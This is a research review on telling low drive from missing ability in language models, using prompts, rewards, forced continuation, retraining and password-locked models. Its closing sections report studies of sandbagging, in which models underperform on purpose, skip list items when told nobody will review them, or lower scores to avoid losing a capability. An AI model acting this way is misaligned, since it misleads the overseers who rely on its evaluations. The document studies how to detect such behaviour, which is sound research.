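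*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary requests for answers in several parts with requests that also tell the model to be very thorough. Without that instruction, models often left out requested parts. The paper concludes that they can write long text but choose not to unless strongly prompted. This is good evidence of low drive on tasks like these, because the models can clearly write another paragraph. In multiplication, though, the steps a model leaves out may also be ones it can't do reliably. An instruction to be thorough also changes the request by telling the model how full an answer the user wants.

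Zhou and Ackerman found that directly asking models for effort improved their writing in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Judges preferred the essays written with this request 84% of the time, but the translations only 62% of the time. A translation has to match its source, so there is less to gain by adding material, and there is nothing to gain by adding material to the exact product of two numbers.

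A prompt can also improve output without asking for more effort. In the same study, some prompts ended by calling the model a "world-class" essayist or translator, and others called it a "skilled" one. Judges preferred the "world-class" version 61% of the time.

A prompt can raise a model's score for no apparent reason. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team trained five models, two of them to score below their ability on certain tests. A second team had to identify the underperforming models. It tried example solutions and 16 other prompts, expecting these to help the underperforming models more. But many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, helped the normal models as much or more.

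Chance may explain part of this. If a model gets half of 100 problems right, and a researcher tries 16 prompts that make no real difference, the best prompt will score about 59% on average. A researcher who reports only the best prompt will therefore find what looks like missing drive in almost any task.

A fairer test of persistence would use four prompts, each adding to the one before. The first asks for the product, the second adds that every digit must be exact, the third sets out the school method, and the fourth tells the model to finish however long it takes. A higher score on the fourth prompt than on the third would be the best evidence of missing drive, because the third already gives the model a clear request and a method. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the third prompt would show how much the score changes from added text alone.

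If the model still fails, it may lack the ability, or the instruction may not have been enough to make it do the work. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped, but their larger towers also required more moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) keeps the tower at 10 discs and varies only how many of the first moves the model has to write.

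The prompt includes a rule for choosing the disc, based on the position of the lowest 1 in the move number written in binary. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its lowest 1 is in the third place from the right, so the model has to move disc 3. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. The paper attributes this to small random errors that accumulate, because the results fit its formula for such errors. But quitting can produce the same kind of curve, so a test to tell the two apart should also look at the length of the wrong answers.

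### Rewards and threats

A promised reward doesn't clarify the request or supply a method, so in principle it is a cleaner test of drive. Higher stakes should get more work out of a model that has something like a motive to avoid work, but shouldn't help a model that lacks the ability.

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight dull tasks that experimental economists use to measure how hard people try. The models did the tasks with and without an offer of money for each right answer, and the offer had no detectable effect.

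A reward couldn't have improved scores on the addition task, because all the models added three numbers of up to three digits perfectly without one. Counting the zeros in a table of 150 zeros and ones is a better test, because each step is easy and the average accuracy was 27%. But Belotti and colleagues presented the table as an image and allowed 2,048 output tokens, including any reasoning. A full count at ten tokens per cell would take 1,500 tokens. A model that misread the image, or ran out of tokens because it used a more verbose format, would have failed however much drive it had.

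*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, arithmetic problems with exact answers, such as converting numbers to another base or finding the day of the week for a date, and promised it praise either for caution or for confident, concise answers. At medium reasoning effort, the model scored 62.5% under both promises. At high effort, it scored 79% when the prompt rewarded caution and 67% when it rewarded confidence. With only 24 runs in each condition, that difference is three answers and could easily be chance. The model's reasoning was also about 550 characters longer when the prompt rewarded caution, but the other prompt had asked for concise answers.

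In a pilot, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had models predict whether other models would answer questions correctly. The predictions were right 81.5% of the time with a fictional money stake and 79.1% of the time without one. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the pilot had only 18 runs, so it couldn't rule out a useful effect.

Discouragement has clearer effects than rewards. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) told five older models, including GPT-4o, that a task was probably too difficult for them and that "there is no point in trying hard". Another model rated their answers lower for effort and performance. An offer of $1,000 had mixed effects, and a threat to take money away worked better than the offer for four of the five models.

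The discouraging prompt tells the model to do less, so a weaker answer may only show that the model follows instructions. It also suggests that the model will fail, and expecting failure may lower drive. To separate these effects, researchers would need one prompt that mentions only the task's difficulty and another that says only that effort is pointless.

Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their motivation before each task. Higher ratings went with better performance, with an average correlation of 0.33, but the ratings reflected more than a wish to do the task. When the models rated separate aspects of motivation, their ratings for interest, challenge and value formed one group, and those for mastery and fear formed another. The two groups had a correlation of 0.66. A low rating could therefore reflect doubts about ability as easily as a lack of drive.

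Consequences can affect how well models write. Zhou and Ackerman told models that winning a writing competition would fund a harmful cause. Even after the researchers removed refusals, judges preferred this writing to writing done with no cause at stake only 40.5% of the time. But models didn't write better for outcomes they had ranked highly, so a model may respond to the general idea of harm without working harder for the outcomes it prefers.

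If offering a model a reward has no effect, that is only weak evidence that a lack of drive isn't the cause. The model never receives the reward, and its training may not have connected such offers with longer work. The reward may also be the wrong one, just as a cigarette won't motivate a non-smoker. If the model simply has a habit of keeping answers short, rewards may not change that.

If a reward doesn't raise a model's score, that should change our minds only a little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reward would raise the scores of 30% of models that lack drive, and chance would produce a similar rise in 5% of models that lack ability. Suppose also that the two explanations are equally likely at first. If the score rises, the probability that the model lacks drive goes from 50% to 86%. If it doesn't rise, that probability falls only to 42%.

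### Making the model continue

Software can also make a model continue when it would otherwise stop. If stopping too soon is the only problem, the model should then complete more steps and get more answers right. A model that lacks the ability is more likely to repeat itself or make new mistakes.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tried this with an Alibaba model they had retrained on 1,000 worked solutions. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software blocked the end-of-reasoning marker and inserted the word "Wait". Accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. The improvement levelled off by the sixth time the software did this, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

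Their main illustration is a mechanical task, counting the letter r in "raspberry". The model went through the word letter by letter but skipped one r and counted two. After writing "Wait", it reread the word and counted three. Its output attributed the first answer to a quick reading, but the working shows that the first count was nearly complete. The extra effort corrected a mistake in work the model had already attempted, so the example isn't good evidence that it had avoided the work.

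Later tests were less encouraging. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that s1's accuracy rose when the software added a fourth "Wait" and fell when it added a fifth. The paper concludes that longer reasoning looked better mostly or entirely because the software had cut the shorter runs off early. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that adding "Wait" made models derived from DeepSeek-R1 reason longer but nearly always lowered their accuracy.

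One possible reason is that "Wait" suggests a mistake even when there isn't one. Suppose each forced check corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. A model that was right half the time would improve to 55%, while one that was right 80% of the time would drop to 76%, and in neither case would the change be evidence about the model's drive.

Longer reasoning also doesn't necessarily include more of the procedure. A model that has estimated 234 × 567 as 131,100 might respond to "Wait" by noting that 200 × 500 is 100,000, so its answer looks reasonable. It would have written more without doing any of the long multiplication. It could instead calculate the rows (1,638, 14,040 and 117,000), which would be progress.

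*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a version that keeps adding "Wait" until the reasoning reaches an exact number of tokens. This controls the length of the reasoning but not its content, so a test on multiplication would still have to count how many of the required digit products the model worked out.

Raising the reasoning-effort setting that developers provide is a gentler way to get more work out of a model. Comparing two settings tests drive only if both leave enough room for the whole procedure. GPT-5's large gain in the multiplication test by Kreitner and colleagues doesn't meet this condition. Dalton's result with a larger token budget for Claude may meet it, but the published averages leave some doubt. In the arithmetic test of GPT-OSS-20B, both settings allowed written reasoning. Accuracy, averaged over the two promises of praise, rose from 62.5% at medium effort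 to 73% at high effort, but with 48 runs at each setting, the difference could be due to chance. A higher setting might also make each step more accurate, in addition to leading the model to take more steps.

A simpler test is to ask the model for the rest of an unfinished answer. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) trained a model on the separate parts of multiplication and then on the whole procedure. At first, the model struggled to give all the steps in its response, so the paper added a program that prompts it repeatedly. The unfinished responses could reflect low drive, but the model had spent much of its training on short parts of the task, so it may have learned to stop after one part.

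MAKER asks the model for one move at a time. *LEAD* (2026) describes a less restrictive method, in which the model decides how many moves to write and then receives the new position in another prompt. This can distinguish stopping early from making wrong moves. If the moves are right each time but the model keeps stopping, its main problem is finishing the task in one response.

### Retraining on a few examples

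Some abilities may not appear with any prompt researchers try. Retraining the model can bring them out, but it can also teach the model something new. How quickly the model improves is a clue to which has happened.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested models whose hidden abilities were known in advance. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then retrained the models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

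On tasks that require long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good solution often recovered most of the performance. One program can't contain all the knowledge needed to solve thousands of other programming problems, so the model must already have had that knowledge. A model that lacks a skill has to learn it from its training examples, and usually needs many more of them.

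Models retrained on mathematics problems of one difficulty level also recovered their ability on the other levels. If long multiplication is a hidden ability, a few worked examples with four-digit numbers should likewise improve performance on much longer numbers. If the model is learning the skill for the first time, the improvement may be limited to numbers close in length to those in the examples.

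Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its examples. Before each training example, they calculate how improbable the model finds the right answer, expressed in bits. A right answer to which the model gives a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one to which it gives a probability of one quarter costs 2. They add up these costs and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the fully trained model:

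EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *nL*

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example *i* before it trains on that example, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the trained model's average loss on new examples. The result, called the excess description length (EDL), estimates how much information the model has absorbed that helps it with new problems.

Suppose two models each train on 100 examples and end with an average loss of 0.2 bits. The first model's loss falls from 5 bits on the first example to 1 on the second, then stays at 0.2, so its EDL is (5 − 0.2) + (1 − 0.2) = 5.6 bits. The second model's loss falls evenly from 5 to 0.2 over the whole set, which gives an EDL of 240 bits. The second model had to learn far more from the examples, so it is less likely to have had the ability at the start.

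A small EDL doesn't prove that an ability was hidden. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model may learn a simple new rule very quickly, because a single example can settle which of many possible rules applies. Early improvement may also come from learning the answer format. They add that a model can score the same before training whether the ability is hidden or missing, and that the number of examples it needs doesn't cleanly distinguish the two cases.

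Some hidden abilities take many training examples to recover. On multiple-choice questions, Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to recover most of the hidden performance. They suggest that a single chosen option gives the model less information than a full written answer and is easier to memorise. A multiplication answer without its working has a similar drawback as a training example. When the researchers built the password into a very small model from the start of training, recovery took two to four times as many examples as when they added it later.

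A model can improve quickly without having had a hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues retrained models on one successful game of tic-tac-toe, and most of them then won nearly every game. The opponent always responded the same way, so the models could win by repeating the same moves.

In another test, retraining a password-locked model on one example raised its score on computer-security puzzles by about 35 percentage points, while supplying the password raised it by only 13. Retraining must therefore have done more than remove the lock. A normal model's score on difficult science questions also rose by 10 points after retraining on one example. Retraining is therefore better at recovering an ability than at showing whether the model had been underperforming.

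When researchers have no good example solutions to train a model on, they can use reinforcement learning to reward right answers. This often worked in the study by Greenblatt and colleagues, but less well in mathematics, where the weak model that the locked one imitated rarely produced anything to reward. A model that hardly ever attempts long multiplication would pose the same problem. If one reply in a thousand were right, a batch of 640 replies, the size used in one of their methods, would contain a right answer a little less than half the time. The model could then fail to learn because it made too few attempts, not because it lacked the ability.

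The choice of training method doesn't show whether a model lacked ability or drive. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it wouldn't have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more common.

The model behind s1 shows how hard the distinction is in practice. Before any forced continuation, retraining on 1,000 solutions had raised its AIME score from 27% to 50%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that the success of so few examples shows the reasoning ability was already latent. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on all 59,000 of their examples brought no substantial further gain, which supports this view. But 1,000 long solutions can contain a lot of new information, and choosing them in other ways, including at random,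 gave AIME scores about 30% lower on average. The choice would probably matter less if the examples had only brought out an existing ability.

Password-locked models are also an imperfect stand-in for models that lack drive, because they imitate a weaker model's answers rather than avoid steps they could take. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing for a lack of drive, since the hidden behaviours it looks for include a tendency to leave work unfinished.

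One test is to retrain only a small, random share of a model's trainable parameters on obvious examples of a behaviour. A model that already behaves that way in some situations should learn to do it generally with fewer changes than one that doesn't. In one experiment, researchers built a model that completed only some of the items in a list if the prompt implied that nobody would review its answer. The test distinguished this model from a normal one, most clearly when they retrained between 10% and 50% of the parameters. But this laziness was harder to detect than the other four behaviours they tested. When they retrained only 5%, even the model built to be lazy struggled to learn to be lazy generally.

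Kane and colleagues measured behaviour, so their results don't show what a model could do if it finished the list. But their method could complement a test of ability. Training an ordinary model on examples of unfinished calculations might show whether it already tends to stop short, if there is a similar model without that tendency to compare it with.

### Failing on purpose

Sandbagging is a kind of failure in which the model has the ability by definition. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the strategic suppression of an ability in certain contexts, and distinguishes it from ordinary failure and from refusals for safety reasons. Developers can induce sandbagging through instructions or training, or it can arise from objectives the model has learned.

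In 2024, researchers found that some models lowered their arithmetic scores when high scores had unwelcome consequences. This shows that a model's dispositions can make it give wrong answers to problems it can solve, although failing on purpose doesn't necessarily save work.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to test for this in Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the prompt, the researchers tell the model that its developers want the best possible answer to every question. They also warn that a model with more than 10 correct answers will lose a capability, and that this model already has exactly 10. They retrain the model to reinforce its belief in the warning. They then use only questions that the same model answered correctly under a plain prompt, which excludes those it could never answer.

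This controls well for ability but not for chance. Even without the warning, a model with an 80% chance of getting each question right would, on a second attempt, miss about a fifth of the questions it got right the first time. Researchers should therefore compare the drop under the warning with the drop in another run without it.

Sandbagging is still hard to detect reliably. In the game run by Taylor and colleagues, before the investigators could retrain the models, they classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly suspected all three normal ones. With retraining, they classified two correctly. Tests of the models' internal activity showed more promise than prompts, but also produced false alarms. In later analysis, training on a single correct demonstration from the affected test restored the performance of both underperforming models. The researchers had deliberately built these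 models to underperform, so the method may work less well on models that underperform for other reasons.

Sandbagging is a poor explanation for ordinary failures at long multiplication. Most requests for a product don't mention any consequence that would give a model a reason to score badly. Ordinary failures also depend strongly on the length of the numbers, whereas deliberate failures should depend mainly on such consequences, since a model can give a wrong three-digit product on purpose as easily as a wrong 13-digit one.

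The table below lists what each test should show if a model lacks only drive, and what it should show if the model lacks ability. These predictions are for a model that has enough room to finish and no access to tools.

| Test | If only drive is missing | If ability is missing | Confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell it to carry out every step | More full attempts, most of them right | Full attempts still contain slips | The prompt may clarify the request or supply a method |
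| Offer a reward or make a threat | More full attempts, if the model responds to the stakes | Little or no change | The score may already be perfect, or the offer may mean nothing to the model |
| Raise the effort setting | The model completes more of the procedure | More text, but few more right answers | The lower setting may leave too little room, and the higher one may improve accuracy per step |
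| Block the end of its reasoning | The model adds the missing steps | Repetition or new mistakes | A forced check may correct slips or spoil right answers |
| Request one step at a time | The steps are right and the task gets finished | Errors remain in the single steps | The program also keeps track of the position |
| Repeat the whole problem | Full attempts are rare but usually right | Full attempts are common but usually wrong | The score alone can't separate these cases |
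| Retrain it on a few worked examples | Fast improvement, including on longer numbers | Slow improvement, mostly near the trained lengths | Simple new skills can be quick to learn, and hidden ones slow to recover |
| Remove a reason to score badly | Scores recover if the model was failing on purpose | No change | Scores vary between runs, and ordinary low drive would also remain |
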